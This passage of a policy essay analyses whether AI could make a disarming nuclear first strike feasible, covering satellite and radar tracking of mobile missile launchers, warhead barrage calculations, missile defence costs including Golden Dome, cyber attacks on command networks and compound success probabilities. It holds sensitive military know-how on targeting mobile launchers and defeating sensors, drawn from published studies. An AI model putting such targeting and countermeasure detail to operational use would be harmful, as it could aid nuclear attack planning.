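In peacetime, Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons that an enemy can locate in advance, so the surprise attacker in pimpale's scenario has to find only submarines. In a crisis, both governments would send the launchers out on the roads. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, warn that a government that saw its enemy's launchers preparing to leave, and believed war was imminent, would have a reason to strike before they dispersed.

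Launchers that have left the garrison can hide under netting, under bridges and in tunnels, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, told the podcast 80,000 Hours. Tunnels hide them best. In 2018 researchers using commercial satellite images identified a North Korean base with deep tunnels for its missiles, according to KETR's *Commercial Satellites Reveal North Korean Missile Base* (2018). In 2021 North Korea fired two missiles from a train, a method previously known only from the Soviet Union and Russia, according to Open Nuclear Network's *The First DPRK Missile Launch from a Railmobile Launcher*.

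Thin covers are less reliable. At the North Korean port of Sinpo, an awning hid a submarine from satellites with cameras, but a commercial radar satellite detected it (38 North, *SAR Imagery Reveals the Presence of Concealed Submarine*, 2020). Camouflage nets therefore have to work against several kinds of sensor at once.

A government can also make a real launcher look like an ordinary vehicle, so that every similar lorry on the road serves as a decoy. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on an intercontinental missile whose launcher looked identical to a common articulated lorry and weighed about as much as a loaded one. Fetter and Sankaran judge that it would have looked the same as hundreds of thousands of other lorries even in the sharpest satellite images. China's DF-31 launcher is more conspicuous, but it can still use ordinary roads. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*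 (2007), the physicist Li Bin of Tsinghua University estimated from photographs that the launcher was 18 metres long and weighed about 56 tonnes with its missile, close to the limits in China's road regulations.

Launchers are easier to find because they seldom travel alone. They need guards with their own vehicles, and most countries keep the warhead crew apart from the launch crew for safety, so the groups have to communicate. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Nuclear Stability and the Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2016) notes that an enemy could follow this traffic with drones, satellites, hacked security cameras or mobile phones. Small satellites can now locate a radio transmitter by comparing the signals each receives. The crews can respond with landlines, very short transmissions or false signals, and Fetter and Sankaran think hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one would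 be fairly cheap.

### What the sensors can see

Satellites with cameras need daylight and a fairly clear sky, which they get over land for about 30 per cent of hours on average. Fetter and Sankaran checked hourly weather records from 2021 for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, and found that satellites could have seen all four at once in only 64 of 8,760 hours.

The time between satellite passes matters as much as the weather. The company Planet had 21 SkySat satellites that together passed over a given place about six times a day, and it planned to raise this to 30 passes a day. Six evenly spaced passes leave gaps of four hours, in which a launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour could travel 160 kilometres. With 30 passes, the gap would be 48 minutes and the distance 32 kilometres. Planet's smaller Dove satellites photograph the whole Earth every day, but each pixel in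 their images covers an area about four metres across. A DF-31 launcher would be four or five pixels long and less than one pixel wide, which is too little information for any software to recognise it reliably.

Synthetic aperture radar works at night and through cloud, and produces detailed images of stationary objects. Another radar mode detects moving vehicles by the slight frequency shift in their echoes. A satellite with both modes could in principle follow a launcher as it stops and starts. According to Fetter and Sankaran, the US Congressional Budget Office examined a system of 21 large radar satellites in 2007. Building it would have cost $33–46 billion, and running it for 20 years would have cost as much again. It could have imaged a given area only 20 to 40 per cent of the time. Raising that to 75 per cent would have taken 88 satellites at about $1 billion each. Congress cancelled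 an early radar programme because of such costs.

Radar satellites have since become much cheaper. The Finnish company ICEYE builds them for $5–10 million each, and their images can show details as small as 25 centimetres. But each scans ground at about a hundredth of the rate of the large satellites in the 2007 study, so matching the scanning rate of one large satellite would take about a hundred of them, costing $0.5–1 billion before launch. The saving per square kilometre scanned is modest, though a hundred small satellites would pass over any one place far more often.

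Aircraft and drones can carry powerful radar much closer to the target and stay there for hours. But they cannot fly over a hostile country in peacetime, and the enemy's air defences can shoot at them in war. Sensors planted beside roads could pick up the vibration of a heavy vehicle, but somebody would have to place and maintain them deep inside that country.

### How far a launcher can move

Suppose an attacker loses sight of a launcher for 15 minutes. At 40 kilometres an hour, the launcher could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of its last known position, an area of about 314 square kilometres. If the attacker lost sight of it for only one minute, the area would be about 1.4 square kilometres.

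Li uses 2.875 kilometres as the distance within which a 100-kiloton warhead would destroy a typical mobile launcher. That gives a circle of about 26 square kilometres, so a single warhead would easily cover the one-minute area. Covering a larger area without gaps requires the circles to overlap, so Li counts only the largest square that fits inside each circle, about 16.5 square kilometres. The 15-minute area would then take 19 warheads.

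These figures assume that the warheads arrive the moment the attacker decides to fire. In reality the launcher keeps moving while they are on their way. If u is the time since the attacker last saw it, f is the flight time of the missile, v is the launcher's speed and r is the lethal radius, the number of warheads is roughly:

n = πv²(u + f)² / 2r²

Doubling the launcher's speed or the total time quadruples the number of warheads needed. If the launcher has to stay on roads, the attacker can ignore the fields between them and needs fewer warheads. Li used China's average road density at the time, 0.17 kilometres of road per square kilometre of land, and assumed a flight time of 14 minutes for a missile fired from a submarine 4,000 kilometres away.

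| Time unseen before launch | Missile flight time | Distance the launcher could cover | Area | Warheads, average roads | Warheads, dense roads or open country |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 min | 9.3 km | 274 km² | 8 | 17 |
| 1 min | 14 min | 10 km | 314 km² | 9 | 19 |
| 15 min | 14 min | 19.3 km | 1,174 km² | 35 | 71 |
| None | 30 min | 20 km | 1,257 km² | 37 | 76 |
| 15 min | 30 min | 30 km | 2,827 km² | 84 | 171 |

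*Calculated for a launcher moving at 40 km/h, with Li's lethal radius and road density.*

Better surveillance helps the attacker a great deal at first. Where roads are dense, cutting the time a launcher goes unseen from 15 minutes to one reduces the barrage from 71 warheads to 19. Watching the launcher continuously only reduces it to 17, because the launcher can still move while the missile is in flight. A launcher confined to a single road is much more exposed, because four warheads would cover the 20 kilometres of road where it could be after 15 minutes.

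Li concluded that mobility alone would not protect China's missiles. He assumed a force of about 20 launchers, each of which would take 8 to 16 warheads to destroy if the United States knew where it was. The United States then had 1,632 such warheads on its submarines. Kristensen and Korda estimate that China now has 132 mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles. Attacking all of them would take 1,056 warheads at eight per launcher, or 2,244 at 17 per launcher. The United States has about 1,370 warheads on its ballistic missiles and would also need some of them for China's 320 silos. A barrage is therefore no longer a practical way to destroy a fully dispersed Chinese force, even with perfect tracking, unless the United States puts many more warheads on its missiles.

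An attacker could avoid the need for a barrage by sending new coordinates to its missiles in flight. Fetter and Sankaran write that the United States has never equipped its nuclear missiles to receive such updates, for fear that an enemy might interfere with the signal and even divert the warhead. Today's ballistic warheads also cannot manoeuvre once the missile has released them, about ten minutes after launch. Hypersonic glide vehicles can change course for much of their flight, but they still take about 19 minutes to cover 6,000 kilometres. Cruise missiles would need hours to reach launchers deep inside Russia or China. If an attacker built a long-range weapon that could accept updates safely, or find the launcher on its own when it arrived, flight time would matter much less and continuous tracking would become far more valuable.

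### Following a launcher by radar

Li tested whether a planned American system of 21 radar satellites could keep a launcher in view for long enough. Each satellite would watch a given place for about 13 minutes before the next took over. He found several ordinary ways for a launcher to drop out of sight.

Buildings and trees block a radar beam that arrives at a low angle. A launcher driving three metres from a row of three-storey buildings would be hidden until the satellite was more than 51 degrees above the horizon. The radar also could not detect moving vehicles when the satellite was above 70 degrees, almost directly overhead. Li put the chance of seeing the launcher between these limits at less than one in four. On a road with broad trees along both sides, there was almost no chance.

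The radar would also lose a vehicle moving at right angles to its line of sight, because the vehicle gets neither closer nor further away and so its echo does not change in frequency. At 20 kilometres an hour on a straight road, the launcher would vanish for 36 to 100 seconds and travel 200 to 560 metres in that time. Nearly every turn would cause a similar gap in tracking. On an empty road the radar would soon detect the launcher again, but after a turn at a busy junction it could not distinguish the launcher from the other vehicles.

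China could also put the launcher inside a flat-sided cover that reflects radar away from the satellite. An object's radar cross-section measures how strongly it reflects radar, and Li assumed 10 square metres for an uncovered launcher. If the cover reduced this to 2 square metres, the United States would need 50 satellites instead of 21. At 0.2 square metres it would need 200, and at the theoretical limit of 0.01 it would need 2,139.

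*Hide and Seek*, MacDonald's 2021 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reached a similar conclusion by another method. MacDonald designed sets of radar satellites, simulated how often they would detect launchers, and modeled attacks on a major power and a weaker one. Tracking the launchers took at least 50 satellites, costing a few hundred billion dollars in total. Cheap countermeasures, some already available, could still defeat the system. In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, a talk at Stanford University, MacDonald said that some were already in use.

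Neither study tested a real radar against a real launcher. The cost estimates are the findings most likely to become outdated, because satellites have quickly become cheaper and Pimpale expects AI to lower their cost further by automating much of their design and production. Needing many satellites is less of an obstacle if each costs a few million dollars. With hundreds overhead, one would often have a clear line of sight when another did not. But more satellites would not help find a launcher in a tunnel, and each new satellite gives the defender a reason to use the covers and decoys that Li describes.

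North Korea would be easier to watch than China because it has about an eightieth of China's area and radar aircraft flying outside its borders could see part of the country. Tunnels would therefore matter more for hiding its missiles.

### Where AI helps

People used to have to search images themselves. There are now far too many for that, but software can search them all. A daily photograph of the Earth's land surface at four metres per pixel contains about nine trillion pixels. In 2017 the US military began Project Maven, which used algorithms to find targets in drone footage from Iraq and Syria, and it has since paid for research on spotting North Korean preparations to launch missiles. AI can also choose where a satellite looks next and combine a radar track with an intercepted radio call. After a launcher passes through a busy junction, AI could compare each vehicle's size and movement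 with the launcher's to find it again, which would repair some of the breaks in tracking that Li found.

The difficulty, as in the search for submarines, is false alarms, because the targets are so rare. Fetter and Sankaran cite a calculation in which software that mistakes other vehicles for launchers only 0.01 per cent of the time still produces about 100 false targets for every real one. That ratio implies about a million other vehicles per launcher. An attacker who could not tell the targets apart would have to multiply the barrages in the table by 100.

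Combining sensors works much better against accidental confusion than against a defender who has prepared for it. If a second sensor checked every suspect and made errors at the same rate but for unrelated reasons, the 100 false targets would shrink to one for every 100 launchers. A lorry that happens to resemble a launcher in a photograph may look quite different on radar, so two sensors together would usually expose the mistake. They would not expose a decoy built to fool both, or a real launcher that looks and weighs the same as a commercial lorry.

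Software can also be wrong without giving any sign of it. In a US Air Force experiment reported in 2021, a targeting program had learned to find a single missile seen at a slant. When the testers gave it data on several missiles seen from almost overhead, it was right 25 per cent of the time while reporting a success rate of 90 per cent, though it obeyed its operators throughout. Newer systems may well cope better with a change of angle, but the defender decides what its launchers will look like in a war and may never show all its countermeasures in peacetime. The attacker would then have to rely on a system trained on the wrong examples, however good the software.

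A defender may not need to know how the attacker's software works to fool it. Fetter and Sankaran describe research in which small changes to an image, designed to fool one neural network, also fooled others built independently. Much of this work used digital images, and it is harder to paint an effective pattern on a lorry that satellites see from many angles. Defences against such changes exist, although a team in 2020 defeated 13 of them. Neither side can be sure of winning this contest. This uncertainty is a much greater problem for an attacker who has to find every launcher than for a defender who needs to save a few.

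### The hunts in Iraq and Iran

In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition searched for Iraq's mobile Scud missiles while Iraq was firing them at Israel and Saudi Arabia. The coalition controlled the air, but Iraq still hid many of its launchers. Thomson (1995), in *Satellite Vulnerability*, took this as a warning about how much a determined state could hide. He added that a country able to track reconnaissance satellites would know when to hide its equipment. Li's advice to China, to move its launchers in cloudy weather and along routes chosen to avoid satellites, also depends on knowing where the satellites are. The first recommendation of a later US Air Force study by Stanley was persistent surveillance that could also tell one target from another.

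Israel hunted Iranian missile launchers in 2025, and Israel and the United States did so in 2026. In both campaigns, aircraft and drones could operate above Iran, which an attacker could not expect to do over Russia or China. Aircraft and drones overhead can watch a road continuously and fire from nearby. If a weapon takes one minute to arrive, a launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within an area of 1.4 square kilometres, and a drone that is still watching can guide the weapon to it. Over a country with strong air defences, the attacker would have to rely on satellites and on missiles that take 14 minutes or more to arrive, by which time the same launcher could be anywhere within an area of at least 274 square kilometres.

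The forces hunting Iraqi and Iranian launchers also did not need to destroy every launcher before it fired. A launcher reveals its position when it fires, and in a conventional war destroying it afterwards still prevents its next launch. In a disarming nuclear strike, the attacker has to prevent the first launch. A conventional campaign also leaves time to learn. During the 1991 war, the American Patriot air-defence system failed at first because its software could not handle incoming Scuds that broke up in flight, and engineers had to make eleven modifications before it worked. Fetter and Sankaran doubt there would be time for such corrections in a nuclear conflict.

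Success over Iran would therefore be weak evidence that a strike on Russia or China would work, unless the attacker could get its own aircraft over their territory. Fetter and Sankaran think stealthy autonomous aircraft, helped by cyber-attacks on the air defences, could conceivably do this one day. Such aircraft would shorten the time a launcher spends unseen and the time a weapon takes to reach it. But they would have to reach every dispersal area unnoticed.

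## Blocking retaliation with missile defence and attacks on command networks

An attacker that hunted every submarine and mobile launcher would probably miss a few. It would then have to stop the missiles they fired, or block the order to fire them. Govind Pimpale, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, has written the fullest argument that AI could make missile defence affordable. His *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) argues that the stronger a country's missile defence is, the less thorough its first strike has to be.

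Suppose the victim has 1,000 warheads and the attacker will accept two of them landing on its cities. Without missile defences, the attacker has to destroy 99.8 per cent of the arsenal. If its defences stop 96 of every 100 warheads, it can leave 50 warheads intact and needs to destroy only 95 per cent. This makes the attack much easier, because the last few per cent are the hardest to find.

A defence that could not stop a full Russian attack could therefore still matter against the missiles left after a first strike. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study by physicists and engineers, warns that planned American interceptors would far outnumber the Chinese missiles likely to survive an American first strike. But a single Russian submarine could fire 16 missiles with about 100 warheads, according to War on the Rocks' *Golden Dome Is Technologically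 and Financially Infeasible*.

### Ground-based interceptors

In the boost phase, a long-range missile's engines burn for three to five minutes, and the missile still carries all its warheads. In the midcourse phase, the warheads coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. In the terminal phase, they fall through the atmosphere for less than a minute.

The United States has one system to defend its mainland against such missiles, the Ground-based Midcourse Defense, with 40 interceptors in Alaska and four in California. Satellites and radars detect a launch within about a minute, and larger radars track the objects the missile releases. A rocket then carries a kill vehicle, a device 1.4 metres long with infrared sensors and small thrusters, towards the predicted meeting point. The kill vehicle picks a target, steers into its path and destroys it by colliding with it.

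Interceptors hit their targets in 11 of the 20 tests since 1999. The American Physical Society doubts that they would do as well in a war. In every successful test, the testers chose a time when the sun lit the target against a dark background. Only two tests used targets that imitated the warheads of intercontinental missiles, and no test involved several missiles at once.

If each interceptor hits with probability p, and one miss does not make another more likely, the chance that a warhead gets past n interceptors is:

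L = (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.55 and the attacker fires four interceptors at each warhead, L is 0.45⁴, or about 4 per cent. Against 50 surviving warheads, the attacker would fire 200 interceptors, and on average about two warheads would get through. The chance of stopping all 50 would be 12 per cent. The present force of 44 interceptors could engage 11 warheads in this way, and the other 39 would face no defence.

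If kill vehicles improved enough to hit 80 per cent of the time, two per warhead would let through the same 4 per cent of warheads, and 100 interceptors would be as effective as 200 current ones. Pimpale thinks AI could bring this improvement quickly, because the current kill vehicles date from the 1990s and depend heavily on software.

The formula assumes that misses are independent, but extra shots do not help if all the interceptors share a design flaw. If there is a one-in-ten chance that a hidden flaw makes every interceptor miss, and each otherwise hits 61 per cent of the time, the average hit rate is still 55 per cent. Nine times out of ten, about one of the 50 warheads would get through, but the tenth time all 50 would. A government could not tell from a handful of tests which of these two systems it had, and the American tests cost $200–300 million each.

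### Decoys

Space has no air to slow a light object more than a heavy one, so a metal-coated balloon follows the same path as a warhead. A missile can release many balloons, or put the warhead inside one so that it looks like the others. It can also break its last rocket stage into pieces. If each of the 50 warheads came with nine convincing decoys, the defender would face 500 objects and need 2,000 interceptors to fire four at each.

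The atmosphere strips away light decoys only in the last ten seconds or so before a warhead explodes. Interceptors that wait until then can protect a single city or base, but covering a whole country would take a very large number of them.

AI would have little useful data for telling warheads from decoys. Every object appears to the kill vehicle's sensors as a point of light until a few seconds before impact. Software could analyse how each point brightens and dims as the object turns, but the other side can change that pattern by altering the object's shape, coating or spin. The American missile defence programme also lacks good examples for training the software. Its testers have used decoys much brighter or dimmer than the warhead, and have programmed the interceptor with the difference in advance. An enemy has good reason to hide its best decoys until a war, as with mobile launchers.

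Pimpale proposes telling warheads from balloon decoys by their mass, which a balloon cannot imitate. A laser pulse would boil off a thin layer of each object's surface, and the escaping vapour would push a light decoy off course but hardly move a heavy warhead. If this worked, it would be a much greater advance than better image recognition, but it would need powerful lasers in the right places. A simpler American project, which would have used lasers on drones to track the objects and tell them apart, lost its funding in the Pentagon's 2022 budget request.

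The surviving forces could also attack the sensors. A one-megaton explosion 400 kilometres up would create a cloud of charged gas more than 400 kilometres wide, and the main American tracking radars could not follow warheads behind it.

### Why most orbiting interceptors are out of position

Hitting a missile while its engines burn avoids the problem of decoys, because the missile has not yet released any. But the interceptor has to be close by, and no ship or aircraft can get close enough to missile fields deep inside Russia or China. A satellite in low orbit can, but only briefly, because it circles the Earth about every 90 minutes. At any moment, most of a constellation is therefore over oceans or other countries.

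Lair, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, estimate how many interceptors this would take. Their model amounts to dividing the area that the satellites pass over by the area that one interceptor can reach:

N = m × 4R² sin L / (v(b − d) + a)²

Here m is the number of missiles launched together, R is the Earth's radius and L is the northernmost latitude to defend. v is the interceptor's speed, b is how many seconds the missile's engines burn, d is how many seconds the defender takes to detect the launch and fire an interceptor, and a is the radius of the launch area.

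China's Hami silo field has 110 silos within a radius of about 25 kilometres. If its missiles burn for 190 seconds, and the defender fires 30 seconds after launch with orbiting interceptors that travel at 4 kilometres a second, an interceptor can reach the field from up to 665 kilometres away. About one in 248 interceptors would be that close, so the defender would need 27,319 in orbit to have one within reach of each of the 110 missiles, and twice as many to fire two at each.

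| Missiles launched together | Time available after launch | Fired after 15 s | Fired after 30 s | Fired after 45 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 North Korean, fast-burning | 100 s | 3,830 | 5,646 | 9,141 |
| 34 Russian Sarmat | 345 s | 2,420 | 2,646 | 2,906 |
| 110 Chinese, one silo field | 190 s | 22,985 | 27,319 | 33,007 |

*Interceptors needed in orbit, from Lair and colleagues, at an interceptor speed of 4 km/s. The Sarmat figure includes 100 seconds after the engines stop, by which time most of the warheads may be on their way.*

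AI could help by shortening the delay before firing. Against the fast-burning missiles, firing after 15 seconds instead of 45 cuts the size of the constellation needed by more than half. Lair and colleagues point out that this leaves practically no time for a human decision, and that the system might fire at a peaceful space launch. An AI that obeys its operators could still make this mistake.

The other side can make interception harder by building missiles that burn for less time. If the Chinese missiles burned for 100 seconds instead of 190, the defender in the same model would need about 130,000 interceptors instead of 27,319. China would have to design new missiles, and they would probably carry less.

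After a first strike, far fewer missiles would be launched together. Scattered mobile launchers would be the easiest to defend against, since each fires one missile from a different place. A submarine is harder because it can fire about one missile a minute from the same patch of sea and use up every interceptor within reach. The American Physical Society estimates that stopping one solid-fuel North Korean missile would take at least 1,600 interceptors in orbit, and stopping ten fired in quick succession would take about 16,000. If a Russian submarine's missiles burned for about as long, stopping all 16 would take about 25,600.

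### Pimpale's case for cheap interceptors

Missile defence has usually had an unfavourable cost-exchange ratio, meaning that it costs more to stop a missile than to build one. In Pimpale's illustration, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the missile's price stayed the same, the attacker would have to spend ten dollars for every dollar the defender spent.

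Pimpale expects this because much of the price of aerospace equipment comes from office work, including design, simulation, software, contracts, documentation and compliance. A star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. Much of the difference is the cost of research and testing, spread over very few units. A country with a large lead in AI could automate much of this work while its rival kept paying people to do it.

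Pimpale forecasts that the price of a ground-based interceptor will fall from about $70 million to about $3 million. He thinks part of that fall would need no AI, because a company like SpaceX could already build the same interceptor for about a quarter of the current price. He considers it highly likely that a defender with hundreds of these rockets, each carrying tens of small kill vehicles, could handle 20 missiles with 16 warheads each.

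He also proposes about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. He assumes that stopping one missile might take 10,000, and multiplies by ten to cover a submarine's salvo. The American Physical Society's estimate is only 1,600 per missile. At that rate, 100,000 interceptors could take one shot at each of about 60 missiles fired together, or several shots at every missile from one submarine. His number is therefore generous, and the argument depends on whether the interceptors could be as cheap as he assumes.

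| | Pimpale's assumptions | Lair and colleagues' assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Mass of each interceptor satellite | 1,000 kg | 715 kg |
| Launch price per kilogram | $100 | About $4,200 |
| Launch cost for each | $100,000 | $3 million |
| Hardware cost for each | $100,000 | $1.3 million |
| Cost of 100,000 | $20 billion | About $430 billion |
| Replacing a fifth each year | $4 billion | About $86 billion |

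*Totals for 100,000 interceptors calculated from each source's prices. The last row applies Lair and colleagues' replacement rate to both.*

Launch prices account for about 70 per cent of the gap between the two totals. Pimpale's figure of $100 per kilogram depends on SpaceX making its Starship rocket fully reusable, and AI may be neither necessary nor sufficient for that. At today's launch price, which he puts at $1,600 per kilogram, his constellation would cost $170 billion.

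AI should matter most for the hardware, where even Lair and colleagues' $1.3 million is a best case. They took it from 1991 estimates for Brilliant Pebbles, an American plan for orbiting interceptors that never flew. The kill vehicles on some of today's ground-based interceptors cost about $60 million each in current prices. Analysts quoted in *Golden Dome costs driven by interceptors, not launch, analysts say* (Albon, 2025) expected the interceptors to cost more than launching them, as they would at anything near $60 million each.

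The satellites would also need regular replacement, because they fall out of low orbit after about five years. Maintaining 100,000 would mean building and launching 20,000 a year, about twice as many as SpaceX's Starlink network has in orbit. At Lair and colleagues' prices, this would cost about a tenth of American defence spending every year.

### What AI would not make cheaper

The accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, show how much automating office work could cut costs. According to Pimpale, research and development makes up 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales 21 to 22 per cent. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent goes on production. If AI did all the research, administration and sales work for free, costs would fall to between a third and a half of today's. A tenfold cut would also require production costs to fall by 70 to 80 per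 cent. Some production spending is on engineers' time, which AI could also save, but the rest is on welding, assembly, materials and purchased parts.

Each American ground-based interceptor sits in a silo that costs about $21 million, and Pimpale doesn't expect AI to make digging and concrete much cheaper. A $3 million interceptor would still cost $24 million with its own silo, so the 200 interceptors in the earlier example would cost $4.8 billion instead of $600 million. He suggests housing several together, which would save money but let an enemy destroy them by hitting fewer targets.

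Decoys can also undo a cost ratio that favours the defender. Four interceptors at $100,000 each would cost $400,000, less than a $1 million missile with one warhead. If the missile also released nine convincing decoys, the defender would need 40 interceptors, costing $4 million.

For each missile China added to the Hami field, the United States would need about 248 more interceptors in space. Those interceptors would cost about $50 million at Pimpale's prices and about $1.1 billion at Lair and colleagues'. China would spend more than the United States only if a missile and its silo cost more than that. The United States would need fewer interceptors if it destroyed most of the silos first, because it would then have to intercept only the surviving missiles. Pimpale's argument is therefore much stronger for missile defence as part of a first strike than for defence against an intact arsenal,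 which he considers implausible.

He acknowledges two weaknesses. AI can design a cheap interceptor, but making hundreds of thousands on schedule depends on practical knowledge that manufacturers gain through production. Nobody could hide such a constellation during the three to five years he thinks it would take to build, so its target could respond by adding warheads, decoys or faster-burning missiles.

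### Golden Dome

Golden Dome, the missile defence programme that President Trump ordered in January 2025, is the nearest thing to a test of these costs. Its head, General Michael Guetlein, puts the price at about $185 billion through 2035, according to El Cronista's *Golden Dome's first mission by 2028*. Congress had provided roughly $22.9 billion by April 2026. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system meeting Trump's full order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Missing the Mark* (2026), a critical report from a budget campaign group, cites an estimate of more than $6 trillion for space-based interceptors alone. The estimates vary so much partly because they assume different numbers of attacking missiles.

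Guetlein has set a much smaller first goal. By 2028, he wants to connect and upgrade existing systems to deter a decapitation strike (a surprise attack on a country's leaders) or an attack by a "rogue nation". He has also described the cost-exchange problem, saying that firing multimillion-dollar interceptors at cheaper weapons cannot work for long.

The orbiting interceptors may not be built. Twelve companies won contracts worth up to $3.2 billion to build prototypes, with tests in orbit due by 2028. But in May 2026, Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Leader Questions Feasibility Of Space-Based Interceptors* reported that the programme would go without them if industry could not supply them at an affordable price. The Pentagon has since removed several companies from parts of the competition after the first round of tests, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in Adevărul's *De ce scutul antirachetă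 „Golden Dome” al lui Trump riscă să aibă*. It dropped SpaceX from the group writing software to control the satellites, and Firefly, one of the companies whose accounts Pimpale used, from the group working on how a spacecraft would fire an interceptor. The same report cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate that the interceptor network would cost more than $700 billion.

That is 35 times Pimpale's $20 billion, although the two constellations differ in size and design. Pimpale is writing about the mid-2030s and a country whose AI has transformed its industry, so Golden Dome's cost does not refute his estimate, but it does show how much would have to change to reach it. Ground-based interceptors have also been getting more expensive. Each interceptor of the next American model will cost more than half a billion dollars, including development, and the Pentagon plans to buy only 31, ten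 of them for testing.

Over the coming decade, missile defence seems unlikely to protect an attacker from a submarine it failed to destroy, but a government planning its forces for the 2040s cannot be as sure of this. The American Physical Society observes that a defence protects decisively only when it is nearly perfect, but affects the arms race immediately. Russia and China have to plan for the interceptors the United States might have in 20 years rather than the 44 it has today.

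### Attacks on command networks

A warhead that survives an attack can't be used to retaliate if nobody can order its launch, so an attacker might try to disrupt the nuclear command system. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) lists the command system's five functions: managing the forces, planning, monitoring the situation, making decisions and directing the forces. If monitoring failed, leaders might not know who had attacked them or with what. If they could not direct the forces, they could not pass on their decision.

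Even a delay could help the attacker, because more of the victim's missiles might be destroyed before they could launch. It could also split the retaliation into small groups of missiles. Interceptors are much more effective against these than against a single large salvo, so disruption and missile defence would reinforce each other.

AI that is good at finding flaws in software might make such an attack easier. But Pimpale, who is optimistic about most of the attacker's tasks, thinks it unlikely that anyone could take over a warning system outright. He expects AI to be more useful for causing confusion, delay or doubt. The victim could also use its own AI to search for the same flaws, with full access to the code.

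Redundancy limits what the attacker can gain. The American system uses links on the ground, in the air, at sea and in space, and Shanahan notes that the US Air Force alone owns over 100 separate nuclear command systems. If an order could travel by five independent routes, and an attacker had a 90 per cent chance of cutting each, it would have only a 59 per cent chance of cutting all five. As with interceptors, the calculation fails if the routes share a weakness, such as a common piece of software. But the attacker would have to know about the weakness in advance, and it could hardly rehearse the attack on the real network without being detected.

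A government can also arrange for retaliation to go ahead without it. British prime ministers write sealed letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Other states could authorise commanders in advance to fire if they lost contact with their leaders. An attacker would then gain little by cutting those leaders off from their forces, and might remove the only people able to order a ceasefire. But pre-delegating authority also lets more people decide to launch, and a commander could mistake a broken radio link for the destruction of the government.

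Peacetime spying on these networks is also dangerous because the target can mistake it for preparation for sabotage. Every nuclear-armed state wants to know how its rivals would order a launch and whether they are preparing one. But spying and sabotage both require access to the network, so a state that discovers an intrusion may not be able to tell which one the intruder intended.

The intruder might not have been looking for nuclear secrets. Shanahan describes a "staggering" number of ordinary military networks and sensors that feed into the nuclear system or could connect to it. A state that broke into one of them to follow troop movements might alarm its rival far more than it intended, especially if the rival discovered the intrusion during a crisis. The rival would also have to wonder whether it had missed other intruders.

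## How certain a disarming strike could be

To disarm its enemy, an attacker must sink the submarines at sea, destroy the mobile launchers and silos, and stop whatever the enemy still manages to fire, all at nearly the same time. AI could make an attacker much better at each of these tasks and still leave it with a poor chance of succeeding at all of them.

### Multiplying the chances

Suppose an enemy has ten submarines at sea, and the attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of destroying all N of them is:

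P = pᴺ

If an attacker has an independent 95 per cent chance of destroying each of ten submarines, its chance of destroying all ten is about 60 per cent. If its chance against each submarine rises to 99 per cent, its chance of destroying all ten rises to about 90 per cent. To be 99 per cent sure of destroying all ten, the attacker would need a 99.9 per cent chance against each.

Targets on land are much more numerous, so the same success rates give far worse results.

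| Targets | 95% each | 99% each | 99.9% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 submarines | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| 132 mobile launchers | 0.1% | 27% | 88% |
| 320 silos | Almost zero | 4% | 73% |
| All 462 | Almost zero | 1% | 63% |

*Chance of destroying every target if the outcomes are independent. The numbers of launchers and silos are Kristensen and Korda's estimates for China. The ten submarines are invented, since China has six.*

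According to Pimpale, a secret US government study found in 1983 that the new MX missile might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos, under generous assumptions. If the chance of destroying each silo had been 99 per cent, about 14 would have survived. A 95 per cent chance of destroying every silo would have required a success rate of about 99.996 per cent per silo.

A small arsenal gives the attacker fewer chances to fail. Against a country with five mobile launchers, an attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one has a 95 per cent chance of destroying all five. If Britain has only one submarine on patrol, an attacker with a 95 per cent chance of destroying it has the same chance of destroying every nuclear weapon Britain has at sea.

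### Failures that several targets share

The attacker would probably use the same detection method against all ten submarines. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that this method fails completely, perhaps because the enemy has learned to disguise the signal. Even if the attacker destroys each submarine 99 per cent of the time when the method works, its overall chance falls from 90 per cent to about 86:

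0.95 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.86

If a method of finding submarines had a 5 per cent chance of failing altogether, more sensors of the same kind could never raise the chance of success above 95 per cent. A second method with the same failure rate would help if it failed for unrelated reasons, because both would then fail together only once in 400 times. But a submarine that slows down and dives deeper is harder to detect both by passive sonar and by its wake, so one countermeasure could weaken both methods.

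Shared failures can raise the chance of complete success. If an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of ten submarines and the outcomes are independent, it destroys all ten about 60 per cent of the time and usually misses just one when it fails. If the submarines instead all survive or are all destroyed, it destroys all ten 95 per cent of the time and misses all ten the other 5 per cent. Half a submarine survives on average in both cases, but in the second case a failure leaves the whole fleet able to retaliate.

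The next table combines the separate tasks for the same invented country. The inputs are guesses, mostly generous to the attacker, but the table shows which tasks matter most.

| Task | After an alert | Surprise attack in peacetime |
|---|---|---|
| The method for finding submarines works | 95% | 95% |
| Attacker destroys every submarine at sea, at 99% each | 10 at sea: 90% | 3 at sea: 97% |
| Attacker destroys every mobile launcher, at 99.9% per target | 132 dispersed: 88% | 20 garrisons: 98% |
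| Attacker destroys all 320 silos, at 99.9% each | 73% | 73% |
| Victim does not launch on warning | 50% | 90% |
| Everything succeeds | 27% | 59% |

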